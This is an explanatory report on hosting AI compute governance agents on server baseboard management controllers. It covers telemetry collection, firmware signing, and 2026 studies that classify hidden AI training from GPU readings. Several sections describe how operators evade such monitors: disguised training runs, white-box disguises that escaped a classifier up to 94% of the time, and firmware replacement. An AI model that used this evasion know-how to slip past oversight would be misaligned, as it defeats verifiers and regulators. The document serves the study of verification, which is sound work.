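# Baseboard management controllers as hosts for AI compute governance agents

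## What a baseboard management controller does and what a governance agent would need from it

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that monitors and controls the server independently of its main processor and operating system. Almost every data-centre server has one. Administrators use it to read temperatures and power draw, list the server's parts, update firmware (the low-level code stored in the hardware) and switch the server on or off remotely. The main processor and operating system, which run the server's workloads, are together called the host.

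Compute governance is AI policy that works through computing hardware. Developers of the largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a regulator can count and trace chips far more easily than data or algorithms. Researchers have therefore proposed programs, here called governance agents, that report on or restrict the use of AI hardware on behalf of someone other than its operator. Most designs would put the necessary functions into future chips. A BMC could run such a program on servers already in use, if it has the access, computing power and security the job requires.

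### A second computer inside the server

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a Black Hat conference presentation on BMC security, describes the controller as "an always-on server attached to your server". This is almost literally true, because a BMC has its own processor, working memory, user accounts and flash storage for firmware and settings, and usually its own copy of Linux. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing the server's disks does not affect any of these.

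The controller is a modest computer. Supermicro, a large server manufacturer, uses ASPEED's AST2600 chip on its recent boards. The chip has two Arm Cortex-A7 cores, a low-power design that was used in inexpensive phones. Supermicro's specification for these boards lists a one-gigabit network connection and 2G or 4G of controller memory, without stating whether G means gigabits or gigabytes. Its older boards use earlier ASPEED chips with slower cores and 1G of memory. A governance agent would have to fit into whatever capacity the controller's ordinary firmware leaves free.

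The controller works while the host is off because the two draw power separately. As soon as a server is plugged in, its power supply feeds a low standby current through the auxiliary rail to the BMC and its memory and flash. The host's processors and GPUs get power only when the server is switched on. The BMC therefore starts before any host software runs and keeps running after the host shuts down. According to Moore, only removing mains power stops it. Shutting down the operating system would not stop a governance agent running on the BMC, but unplugging the server would, so anyone relying on the agent's records would need a rule for handling gaps in them.

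Some boards give the controller a dedicated network port, with its own cable to a separate management network. On others it shares a port with the host, and the network card sorts incoming packets and passes the controller's traffic to it over a side channel. Either way, the operator owns the switch at the other end of the cable and can therefore block an agent's reports to an outside party.

The controller is also not completely separate from the host. Moore counts five buses between the two machines, and each can act on the other through them. The controller can present a virtual disk for the host to boot from, and researchers have used it to read host memory on some HPE and Dell models. Software with full privileges on the host can change the controller's settings, on some models without a BMC password.

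### One command, from the network to the motherboard

Suppose an administrator wants to switch on a server remotely. Her management program sends an encrypted web request to the BMC's own network address, naming the server and the action. The web service in the BMC's firmware checks her user name and password, then whether her account may change the power state. It passes the request to the firmware's power control code, which sets a signal on a line to the motherboard, commonly the same signal that pressing the front-panel button produces.

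Another chip then supplies the server's components with their various voltages in the fixed order they need. Axiado's *AI-Based Cybersecurity for Next-Generation Data Center Servers* explains that board designers have traditionally used a programmable logic chip or a microcontroller for this sequencing. Next, the host's processor starts, runs its boot firmware and loads the operating system. Meanwhile, the BMC reads a status line that confirms stable power and reports the new state to the administrator. No host software takes part in the decision to turn the server on, which makes the BMC interesting as a place for enforcement. But the power-on command ends as an ordinary electrical signal, which a technician at the open server may be able to supply by hand.

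The request in this example follows Redfish, a web-based standard for server management that the industry body DMTF first published in 2015. Redfish gives each server, power supply or processor its own address, and a program reads or changes it with ordinary web requests and structured text. The older standard is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which an Intel-led group published in 1998 and updated to version 2.0 in 2004. IPMI would carry the same power-on instruction as a compact binary message. Many controllers, including Supermicro's, accept both standards.

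IPMI also ranks its user accounts by privilege. In 24 of the 25 product entries that Moore tabulated, the firmware assigns the power-on command to the middle-ranking Operator level. Creating accounts and updating firmware require the Administrator level, the highest an account can hold.

IPMI and Redfish define messages, and the controller's firmware receives and acts on them. Most of this firmware is proprietary. HPE and Dell sell servers with their own firmware, iLO and iDRAC respectively, and AMI supplies MegaRAC to other manufacturers. OpenBMC is the open-source alternative, a Linux-based firmware that has been a Linux Foundation project since 2018. Arm's *Pre-silicon simulation and validation of OpenBMC UEFI on Neoverse RD-V3* lists four protocols that OpenBMC supports: IPMI, Redfish, PLDM and MCTP. PLDM and MCTP operate inside the server. MCTP transports messages between the controller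 and components such as GPUs or network cards, and PLDM defines messages for reading sensors, identities and firmware versions. An outside Redfish request for a GPU's temperature can therefore trigger a PLDM exchange inside the server.

With common standards, the same governance agent could in principle work across many makes of server. However, the standards specify the format of messages more strictly than their content, and manufacturers differ in which readings they provide.

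Firmware signing and the root of trust determine who could install such a program. With firmware signing, the manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to each firmware image, and the controller rejects any image whose signature does not match. A root of trust is the hardware or code that every later security check depends on being correct. It typically holds the keys and verifies the first firmware before that firmware runs. Supermicro lists signed images across its range, but a hardware root of trust only on boards with the AST2600. If signing works as intended, only the holder of the signing key, normally the manufacturer, can add an agent to the firmware or remove it. A regulator who wanted an agent on existing servers would therefore need the manufacturers' help, or servers whose owners can install firmware signed with their own keys.

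### Three jobs for a governance agent

One of the agent's jobs would be to observe how the server is used. It would collect telemetry (regular readings of power, temperature, utilisation and similar quantities), from which a verifier, the party that checks compliance, would infer what the server had been doing. Much of this data is already available. Supermicro's specification, for example, includes current and historical power values and GPU monitoring. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for trustworthy monitoring hardware on AI chips, describes power consumption as hard to falsify without physical modification. It suggests that power patterns could help identify types of workload and cross-check other figures. However, power readings do not identify the model being trained or its training data.

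A program elsewhere on the management network could gather the same readings through Redfish without any change to the controller. An agent on the controller, however, can keep recording through a network outage and sign the readings close to their source. To do this, it needs a dependable clock, storage that nobody can rewrite undetected, and a secret key that the operator cannot copy. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include accurate timekeeping, to support time-dependent rules, and confidential data storage, partly because someone with a stolen key could falsify the device's claims.

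The agent would also account for hardware by reporting which GPUs a server contains, with their serial numbers and firmware versions. A verifier could then compare the report with a register of chips and notice if any were missing. Controllers already keep component inventories, but a serial number is just text, which altered firmware can change. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what a device is and what firmware it runs, would be stronger. Under SPDM, an attestation standard, a component proves its identity with its own key and reports signed measurements of its firmware. Supermicro lists SPDM support only on its two most recent generations of boards, and support in the controller is of little use unless the GPU has it too.

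The most ambitious job for an agent is to enforce a limit. A BMC can cap a server's power draw, turn the server off or decline to turn it on, and an agent could tie any of these to a licence that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme, offline licensing, in which the AI chip itself operates only while it holds a valid licence. A limit in the BMC would be cruder because it acts on the whole server, so an operator could escape it by moving the GPUs to another chassis. It also needs a rule for what the server does when the agent fails. If the server keeps running, an operator can evade the limit by making the agent fail, but if it stops, a software bug could shut down a data centre.

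Petrie and Aarne would like their monitoring processor to repeat part of the AI computation and compare results, which is more demanding. They suggest enough capacity to double-check one of the 192 processing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. Two small Arm cores have far less capacity than that. An agent on a BMC could record, sign and switch, but it would be largely unable to verify what the GPU reports about its own work.

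### Who runs the server, and who is asking

How much that trust matters depends on whose conduct is in question. In the easier case, an honest operator (a cloud company that runs the servers) wants to know, for legal or commercial reasons, whether a tenant (a customer who rents them) is training a very large model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, finds that these companies can probably use data already widely available to them to tell whether a workload is large-scale training or the everyday running of a finished model, and how much computation it consumed. Checking which model or data a customer used is largely impossible without looking at confidential material.

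A BMC is well suited to monitoring rented machines because the tenant controls the machine's software but has no account on the controller, and the operator can take readings without installing anything on the host. The tenant may still disguise the workload. A tenant who rents an entire physical server and has full privileges over its operating system could also attack the agent through the buses that connect the host to the controller.

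The harder situation is an operator who is itself under inspection: a company that must prove compliance to a regulator, or a state that must prove it to its treaty partners. This operator owns the controller, the management network and the building, and it holds the administrator password. Moore lists what one BMC login reaches:

- the host's keyboard, screen and mouse
- its boot media
- its power supply
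- its serial console
- the controller's own firmware update

The last item matters most here, because an operator who can load new firmware can load a version without the agent, unless firmware signing prevents it. The controller's independence from the operating system is useful against a tenant but does little for a verifier when the same party administers both the controller and the operating system.

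Petrie and Aarne further divide such operators into covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. A company breaking domestic rules would be a covert adversary, and they expect it to confide in only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, though they also cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens took part. A state could assign hundreds of specialists and might have influenced the design of the equipment beforehand. Against covert adversaries, it is enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector would find. An overt adversary openly abandons its commitments, so the restriction itself has to withstand attack because evidence of tampering would come too late to help.

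So the jobs need different levels of security. An agent that observes use or counts GPUs is useful if cheating across many servers would probably be detected, whereas one that enforces a limit against a determined state has to withstand attempts to remove it. In both cases, Petrie and Aarne's standard is that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors, which does not require perfect security.

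### Where the idea stands among hardware proposals

O'Gara and colleagues survey what researchers hope to build into AI hardware: verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used, proof of which chips were connected to each other, proof of a chip's location, and offline licensing. Much of this requires changes to the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new functions to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the new generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

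The main argument for the BMC is that a firmware update could put an agent on it without waiting for a new generation of chips. The controller is already in the server, it runs separately from the operating system, and administrators reach it through common standards. It also has little effect on the speed of the AI computation, so changing it is less likely to slow the customer's work.

Petrie and Aarne have already named the BMC as a component that could be replaced or repurposed to serve as their "Guarantee Processor", the part that checks compliance. They focus mostly on its plug-in form, the Datacenter Secure Control Module, which an operator can exchange without replacing the motherboard. This module already has access to board information such as power use, and it might be possible to configure it to read the GPU's memory. However, data moving between GPUs does not pass through it,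 so an attacker may find it easier to feed it false readings. That data does pass through the network card, which Petrie and Aarne call a strong candidate for the same role. The module's easy replacement would help a technician install a verifier's version, but it would also make it easy for an operator under inspection to remove it.

They cover the BMC in a short entry in a list of options. Nobody appears to have published a fuller design for governance software on the controllers already in deployed servers.

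*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the feasibility of each on a four-level scale, which helps in judging how ready related ideas are. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version exists but a robust one does not.

| Feasibility level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
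| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring; physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry; software-based location checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering of computation on the chip; hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear path to construction | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

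None of the 20 is a BMC agent, but some are related to its three jobs. Observing use resembles power monitoring, and accounting for hardware would feed a chip registry. Enforcing a limit resembles disabling chips remotely, which Ansari rates as R&D on technical grounds and speculative on political grounds. These ratings do not automatically apply to a BMC agent, because Ansari's power monitoring starts from electricity meters for a whole facility, and the registry tracks chips from factory to destruction, which requires far more than an inventory program.

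NVIDIA's H100 GPU already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and reusing them would be the cheapest way to meter AI computation. Ansari considers this approach "the weakest against adversarial actors", because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. A BMC agent that collected GPU readings would have the same problem, since it would receive only what the GPU's firmware reported. Ansari would still use the counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate as honest operators monitoring their tenants.

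The case is weaker against an operator under inspection, though how much weaker depends on the adversary. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid reporting rules to attack software more than hardware, for instance by modifying firmware where the start-up checks are weak, and argues that signed firmware and hardware roots of trust can in principle counter this. Well-resourced groups could add selective physical attacks, and states could compromise the supply chain. These are one author's assessments of the published literature, made without a formal survey of experts, and the verdict on counters rests on how engineers built them rather than on an attempt to falsify them. The reasoning also depends heavily on the BMC's own firmware protection. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder lasting,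 hidden access to an entire fleet.

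## Collecting power and GPU readings through the controller, as on the Summit supercomputer

Engineers have already used BMCs to monitor thousands of servers at once. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 4,626 servers, each with two IBM processors and six NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Its engineers needed live readings from every server to match the cooling plant to the machine's workload. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2019) reported that the servers' BMCs, which ran OpenBMC, supplied more than 460,000 readings a second.

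The system was designed to save energy, not to monitor users. But it collected the power and temperature of individual components every second, without any software on the host, and this is much of the data that would be useful to a governance agent observing a server.

### From a sensor to the central archive

*Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) describes how Summit's power readings were collected. Sensing circuits in the node measured power, and an on-chip controller, a small management unit inside the main processor, passed the measurements to the BMC. When a value changed, the BMC sent it over the separate management network to a service node. The dataset *OLCF Summit Supercomputer GPU Snapshots During Double-Bit Errors and Normal Operations* identifies the method as OpenBMC's event subscription, in which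 a collecting program subscribes once and the BMC then sends updates without further requests.

Each of 16 service nodes collected readings from 288 controllers and forwarded them in batches to Kafka, a program that distributes a data stream to several recipients. Some recipients produced near-live displays for the engineers, and another compressed the data for long-term storage. About 100 readings arrived from each compute node every second, taking 4.1 seconds on average to reach the point of analysis. That delay would hardly matter to a verifier looking for training runs that last days or weeks. Shin and colleagues report no effect on the scientific programs, because the whole route bypassed the host.

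Sending only changed values saves bandwidth, but a controller that sends nothing may have a steady reading or may have been disconnected. A governance agent built this way would need to send a regular signal even when nothing had changed.

The amount of data was manageable, although the paper's two figures for it do not match. Shin and colleagues report a compressed stream of 1 MB per second and a year's archive of 8.5 TB, but 1 MB per second adds up to about 31.5 TB in a year. Further compression on disk might explain the difference, though the paper does not give this explanation. Even the larger figure is less than 7 GB per node per year, so storage would not prevent anyone from keeping a similar archive for AI servers.

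The archive also appears to have gaps. Its main table has 134 billion rows for 12 months. If each row holds one node's readings for one second, complete coverage of 2020 would have produced about 146 billion rows, so roughly 8% are missing. Maintenance explains some of the missing data. Such gaps do little harm to a study of energy use but would matter to a verifier.

### How far the Summit readings could be trusted

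Each reading measured power over 500 microseconds, or 0.05% of the second it represented. If a program's power use rose and fell several times a second, the reading might catch a peak or a trough. The BMCs did not provide energy accumulators, which keep a running total of energy used, so the researchers estimated energy from the power readings. To reduce the error, they grouped the readings into ten-second windows and worked mainly with each window's average, minimum, maximum and spread.

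The timestamps were also imprecise because the system added them only where it combined the data, on average 2.5 seconds and at most 5 seconds after the measurement. This makes it harder to establish the order of events on different nodes. The recorded time of each reading also depended on a central machine run by the operator.

Shin and colleagues checked the totals against independent meters on the main switchboards, which supply electricity to the racks. The summed node readings differed from the meters by 11% on average, and the BMC figures were too high by a mean of about 129 kW per switchboard. The error was steady, though, and the rises and falls in the readings closely matched the meters in timing and size. The offset varied slightly between switchboards, which the researchers attributed to an unidentified external factor.

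A verifier can handle a steady error more easily than a random one, because once it knows the usual gap between meter and controller readings, a sudden change in that gap could indicate falsified readings. This check would catch only large-scale cheating. A Summit node drew at most 2.3 kW, while the switchboards in the comparison carried roughly 1 to 2 MW each, so false readings from a few nodes would be too small to notice in the total.

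The readings were easily good enough to show large jobs starting and stopping. Summit drew 2.5 MW when idle and 13 MW at its peak, and its steepest rise in 2020 was 5.79 MW within ten seconds. Across more than 840,000 jobs, a job's maximum power correlated strongly with its size class, which was based on the number of nodes it used. But the researchers relied on the scheduler, the program that assigns work to nodes, to tell which job was running where. An operator under inspection could falsify the scheduler's log, so a verifier would want to know how much it could learn from the power readings without that log.

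Anyone can study this question with the dataset *Long Term Per-Component Power and Thermal Measurements of the OLCF Summit System*, which covers a machine with 27,756 GPUs. The main columns Shin and colleagues list for it include each GPU's power and its core and memory temperatures, but not its utilisation.

### What earlier studies inferred from power alone

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tried to identify programs using a single power sensor. They worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017, partly in response to misuse such as researchers mining cryptocurrency on a publicly funded supercomputer in 2014. Their sensor measured the electric current supplying a rack of 36 nodes with ordinary processors, and recorded it 120 times a second.

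They ran 12 benchmarks, programs that imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each. Two finished too quickly to provide enough data, which left ten. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and calculated 24 features describing the level of the current and how it fluctuated. Then they fed groups of four windows into a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

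With one program running at a time, the method identified three of the ten perfectly. It also did well on three others, but the remaining results were uneven:

| Program | Precision: share of identifications that were correct | Recall: share of the program's samples found |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE | 100% | 100% |
| BT | 94% | 97% |
| SP | 94% | 84% |
| LU | 89% | 100% |
| MG | 100% | 55% |
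| EP | 51% | 76% |
| CG | 50% | 3% |
| IS | 17% | 100% |

The classifier easily recognised programs with a high power draw or a distinctive power pattern. It often confused EP, which drew an almost constant current, with CG. It also mistook samples of most other programs for IS, a sorting program.

To imitate a rack shared by several users, Copos and Peisert added recordings of other programs to the recording of the one they wanted to identify. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but even with ten others present, they identified MINIFE with precision and recall of about 93%. The method worked best on programs that used the most resources, which is encouraging for a regulator interested in very large jobs.

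The results do not carry over directly to a BMC, however. The classifier could recognise only the programs in its training data, each benchmark always ran with the same input, and nobody tried to disguise a workload. The sensor also took 120 readings for every one that Summit's controllers sent, and Copos and Peisert thought even this rate limited their accuracy. But a BMC measures each node separately, so it would not have to tell apart the jobs on different nodes of a rack.

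Libri, Bartolini and Benini (2018) wanted much finer readings and decided against using the BMC. Their system, *DiG* (short for "Dwarf in a Giant"), measured each node's power every 20 microseconds, with a precision error below 1%. The BMC would have needed an extra converter to read their power sensor, and it had no hardware support for the protocol they used to synchronise clocks to within a microsecond. Its ARM11 processor was too old for the analysis they planned. They were also reluctant to add work to a component that keeps the node in safe working condition.

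Libri and colleagues therefore added a BeagleBone Black, a cheap single-board computer, to each of the 45 nodes of a cluster called D.A.V.I.D.E., where the system had been running since November 2017. The boards still obtained readings for individual components through the existing management system, but much less often, with 89 values every five seconds over IPMI and 242 every ten seconds from the on-chip controller. Today's AST2600 controllers have newer processors than the one the team rejected, but the safety concern remains because a governance agent would share the BMC with the software that monitors the server's health.

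In one test, Libri and colleagues compared a program limited by memory speed with one limited by the processor. The two looked the same in coarse power readings, but finer readings showed clearly different rapid fluctuations. The system could also detect routines that repeated every 90 microseconds. A BMC that reports once a second can show that a server is busy but would miss these signs of what it is doing.

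The added boards could also analyse data sampled at lower rates locally. Borghesi, Libri and colleagues (2019), in *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems*, gave each board a small neural network trained on two months of its node's normal behaviour. When the researchers deliberately changed the processors' frequency settings, the networks detected the changes with a reported accuracy of 90% to 95%. Each check used 166 measurements and took 11 milliseconds on the board's small Arm processor.

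This suggests that a governance agent could analyse readings on similarly modest hardware and send a verifier only the result, which would reveal less about a customer's work than the raw data. But spotting a known type of misconfiguration is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar workload that someone is trying to hide. None of these studies tried to detect AI training, though researchers have since built classifiers specifically for that.

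### Why node power is not enough

A more recent dataset combines the two ways of collecting telemetry. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) presents 28 days of readings from about 70 nodes at the Orfeo data centre in Trieste, most taken every second. The BMCs supplied each node's total power over IPMI. NVML, NVIDIA's library for reading GPU telemetry in-band (through the host's operating system), supplied each GPU's power, temperature, utilisation, memory use and clock speed.

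The dataset shows that one-second power readings from BMCs are practical on a mixed collection of current servers as well as on a purpose-built supercomputer. The accuracy of these readings varies by manufacturer. Pasianotto and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found deviations of about 5% from external meters. Their GPU readings, however, depended on software on the host, which a tenant with full control of the operating system could stop or alter.

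Node power alone would give a verifier a poor measure of the energy used by the GPUs running a model, as tests on a node with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs show. The researchers ran three language models on two, four or eight of the GPUs and measured the energy needed to generate text. The GPUs assigned to the model accounted for only 31% to 58% of the node's energy. The rest went to idle GPUs, the main processors, fans, memory and other parts.

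Energy use was also an unreliable measure of work done. When Pasianotto and colleagues moved GPT-OSS-120B from two GPUs to eight, it still generated about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, but the node used a third more energy per token. A verifier who assumed energy use was proportional to computation would have concluded the node was doing a third more work. These tests involved trained models answering requests, and training may divide the energy differently. In either case, readings from individual GPUs would help avoid this mistake.

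### GPU readings available without the host

The BMCs of current eight-GPU servers provide some of this information, according to manufacturers' documentation. Cisco's (2026) guide to the UCS C880A M8, a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, describes a BMC page that lists all eight. Another page shows temperatures, fan speeds, voltages, energy readings and indicators of throttling, which is when a component slows down to stay within its limits.

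NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* covers the DGX B300, the company's eight-GPU server. It lists thermal, power and cooling sensors, the GPU power limit, and an event service that lets the BMC send notifications without being polled. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes DPS, a program that collects "power consumption metrics and performance telemetry" from several DGX models over Redfish and can also set power limits for individual components.

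The evidence is much stronger for power and temperature than for the readings that describe a GPU's activity:

| Reading | Through the BMC of current eight-GPU servers | Standard Redfish or vendor extension | Refresh interval through the BMC | In-band at Orfeo, every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes, on the DGX H100, H200, B200 and B300 | Standard on the B300, through a resource called EnvironmentMetrics | Not established | Yes, for each GPU |
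| Temperature | Yes, on the DGX B300 and Cisco's server, though not confirmed for each GPU | Redfish sensor data on the DGX B300 | Not established | Yes, for each GPU |
| Utilisation | Not established | Not established | Not established | Yes, for each GPU |
| Memory use | Not established | Not established | Not established | Yes, for each GPU |
| Clock speed | Not established | Not established | Not established | Yes, for each GPU |
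| Link traffic | Not established | Not established | Not established | For network ports, but not for links between GPUs |

The controllers may well provide more than this. NVIDIA's phrase "performance telemetry" could include utilisation or clock speeds. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* also lists a telemetry catalogue for its data-centre products and an out-of-band management specification for eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's Mission Control manual has about 16 pages on Redfish metrics for the rack-sized DGX GB200. A regulator would need specifications this detailed, or tests on actual servers, before deciding what an agent could measure.

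How often the controller refreshes its readings matters as much as which readings it provides. If the controller updates a value only every ten seconds, an agent that requests it every second will mostly get repeats. The refresh intervals on Summit and D.A.V.I.D.E. are a poor guide to other hardware because both machines used IBM processors and an IBM on-chip controller to supply the data.

Support can also vary within one manufacturer's range. Lenovo's *GET* reference page for GPU environment metrics describes a Redfish address that returns the power of an individual GPU, but only for NVIDIA GPUs in servers with AMD processors. Lenovo's page for metric reports lists processor and memory utilisation, which are unavailable on its AMD systems, and no GPU report. An agent that used both GPU power and processor utilisation would therefore lack one of them on either type of server. A rule that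 required only "Redfish support" would not guarantee the readings a verifier needs. It would have to name each reading and how often the controller must update it.

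## Detecting AI training from telemetry in the experiments of 2026

In 2026, several researchers tested whether readings from a GPU can reveal AI training, and some also disguised the training to see whether their methods would still detect it. Detection usually worked well when the readings were trustworthy and came directly from the GPU. No one took the readings through a BMC, so it is less clear how well a governance agent running on a BMC would detect training.

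### Why training looks different from inference

Inference, or running a finished model, needs only a forward pass, in which the GPU feeds text through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the GPU works out how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) contributed to errors in the output. The optimiser update then adjusts the parameters, and the cycle starts again.

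The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes this as a physical limit on concealment. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it. However, high power draw alone is weak evidence of training, because a busy inference service can draw as much power as a training run by processing more text.

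In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current supplied to a GPU and found that the optimiser update made training stand out more than any other step did. The update is probably limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed, so the GPU's activity drops briefly.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of an AMD GPU running inference on a small Llama language model. The GPU computed intensively for about a second while it processed the prompt (prefill), then took about two seconds to generate the answer (decode), limited by memory speed. Prefill is easier than decode to confuse with training because both prefill and training keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

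Training on several GPUs also requires regular communication, because the GPUs have to combine their results before they update the model. Rahman and Tajdari found multi-GPU training easier to detect than training on one GPU. They attribute this to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. None of the readings they describe measures this traffic, so their method presumably picked up its effects on readings such as power.

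### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML to record nine signals every second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processing cores and memory, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and host. None of these reveals the model or its training data.

The researchers collected readings from nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs.

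They divided the recordings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each one. Some features described the level and spread of a signal, and others described how it repeated or changed over time. A random forest, the same type of classifier that Copos and Peisert used, then decided whether each window showed training. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on runs that they had kept out of its training data:

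| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall: share of training windows found | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate: share of other windows wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |

Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. These figures cover almost all the runs together, including disguised training. The classifier's training data excluded the test runs but included other examples of the same disguises.

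The method worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When the classifier was trained on eight of the GPU models and tested on the ninth, it identified undisguised workloads with 100% accuracy for eight of the nine models tested this way and over 99% for the other, the B200. A regulator with data from a good range of GPUs might therefore not need to retrain the classifier for each new model. Classifiers trained on only one GPU model were less reliable, and those trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

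Unfamiliar workloads were somewhat harder to classify. When Rahman and Tajdari left out each ordinary workload in turn, average accuracy on the omitted workload was 97.6%. Real data centres also run a wider variety of jobs than the study did. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is how commercial chatbots operate.

The changes over time were essential to the method. In a separate test on an H100, the researchers ran 286 configurations of non-training jobs, mostly inference. In 101 of them, the ratio of computation to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so a classifier using only this ratio could not have distinguished those 101 from training.

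Power readings alone may contain much of the pattern needed to detect training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes a single-GPU test of a program that had learned only from the training of Llama models. The program rated the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to Llama training, and rated inference and the training of an image classifier as less similar. BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. A rule based on such a method would need to define which kinds of training it covers.

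### How well disguises worked

Rahman and Tajdari also ran a contest between an evader and a monitor. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. This produced 20 families of disguise, including two white-box ones designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings.

| Disguises in the test | Training detected |
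|---|---|
| All families, after the classifier had seen examples | 100% |
| Unseen families, without white-box disguises | 95.2% on average |
| Unseen families, with white-box disguises | 92.2% on average |
| Unseen white-box disguises | 43% for one family, 87% for the other |
| Unseen disguises for training on several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |

The averages weight every family equally, so they overstate how well the classifier would detect an evader, who would choose the disguise that worked best. Even without white-box access, the most successful family reduced detection to 59%.

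The white-box results suggest that operators should not have a copy of the classifier. These disguises escaped the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time, although retraining on examples restored detection to 100%. An agent in BMC firmware would be difficult to keep secret because every operator would have a copy to study. Running the classifier on the verifier's computers might be safer, but the controller would then have to send raw readings instead of only the result.

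The high detection rate on several GPUs is reassuring because training the largest models takes thousands of them. But the study tested at most eight GPUs in one machine. It also did not test attempts to disguise training with custom GPU code, which a well-funded developer could write.

Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises of their own and measured the slowdown on four language models. Training throughput fell by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. This might deter a company racing competitors, but a state with spare chips might accept it.

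### What a 3% error rate means for 10,000 GPUs

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how common training is. Suppose 100 of a data centre's 10,000 GPUs are training, and a verifier checks each GPU once with the accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari reported:

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that are training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other GPUs | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
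| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

About a quarter of the flags are correct. The classifier finds nearly all the training, but there are so many GPUs not running training that a small error rate among them produces three times as many false flags as correct ones. In the original study, 97.4% of the flags were correct because training was much more common in the data.

The verifier could set a stricter threshold, which would reduce false flags but miss more training. It could also require two flags in a row. If the errors in the two checks were independent, about 98 of the training GPUs and nine of the others would remain flagged, so more than nine in ten flags would be correct.

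In practice, the errors are not independent. The classifier makes a mistake when a job resembles training, and the same job will often still resemble it half a minute later. The 101 configurations that matched training in the H100 test show that the resemblance can come from a job's setup, which may not change for days.

If a tenth of the 303 wrongly flagged GPUs, about 30, were running jobs of this kind, the classifier would flag them at every check. After two checks, about 38 GPUs would be wrongly flagged instead of nine, and roughly 72% of the flags would be correct. More checks would clear the remaining GPUs flagged by chance, but not these 30. The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, since the published error rates do not show how often mistakes repeat within a job.

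Readings from other GPUs would provide some new evidence. A large training run keeps many GPUs on the same cycle for days, so a verifier could look for groups of flagged GPUs instead of treating each one separately. However, a popular inference service may also run one model on hundreds of GPUs. If the classifier mislabeled one of them as training, it would probably mislabel the others too.

A flag would therefore be a reason to ask the operator for an explanation or inspect the job's records, not proof of a violation. Thirty such inquiries might be manageable, but three hundred after every round of checks would not be, especially if each required a customer to disclose confidential work.

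### Which of the nine signals a BMC can obtain

Rahman and Tajdari read their signals in-band, where a tenant could tamper with them. Collecting the signals through the BMC would avoid this weakness, provided the BMC can obtain them.

The manufacturers' documentation confirmed that the controller can read power and temperature, but did not establish whether it can read most signals of GPU activity. A configuration file that Google publishes for OpenBMC gives a better idea of what the controller can read on one recent product, NVIDIA's GB200. The file describes the GPU to the controller and lists the readings available from it, including power, temperature and the share of memory in use.

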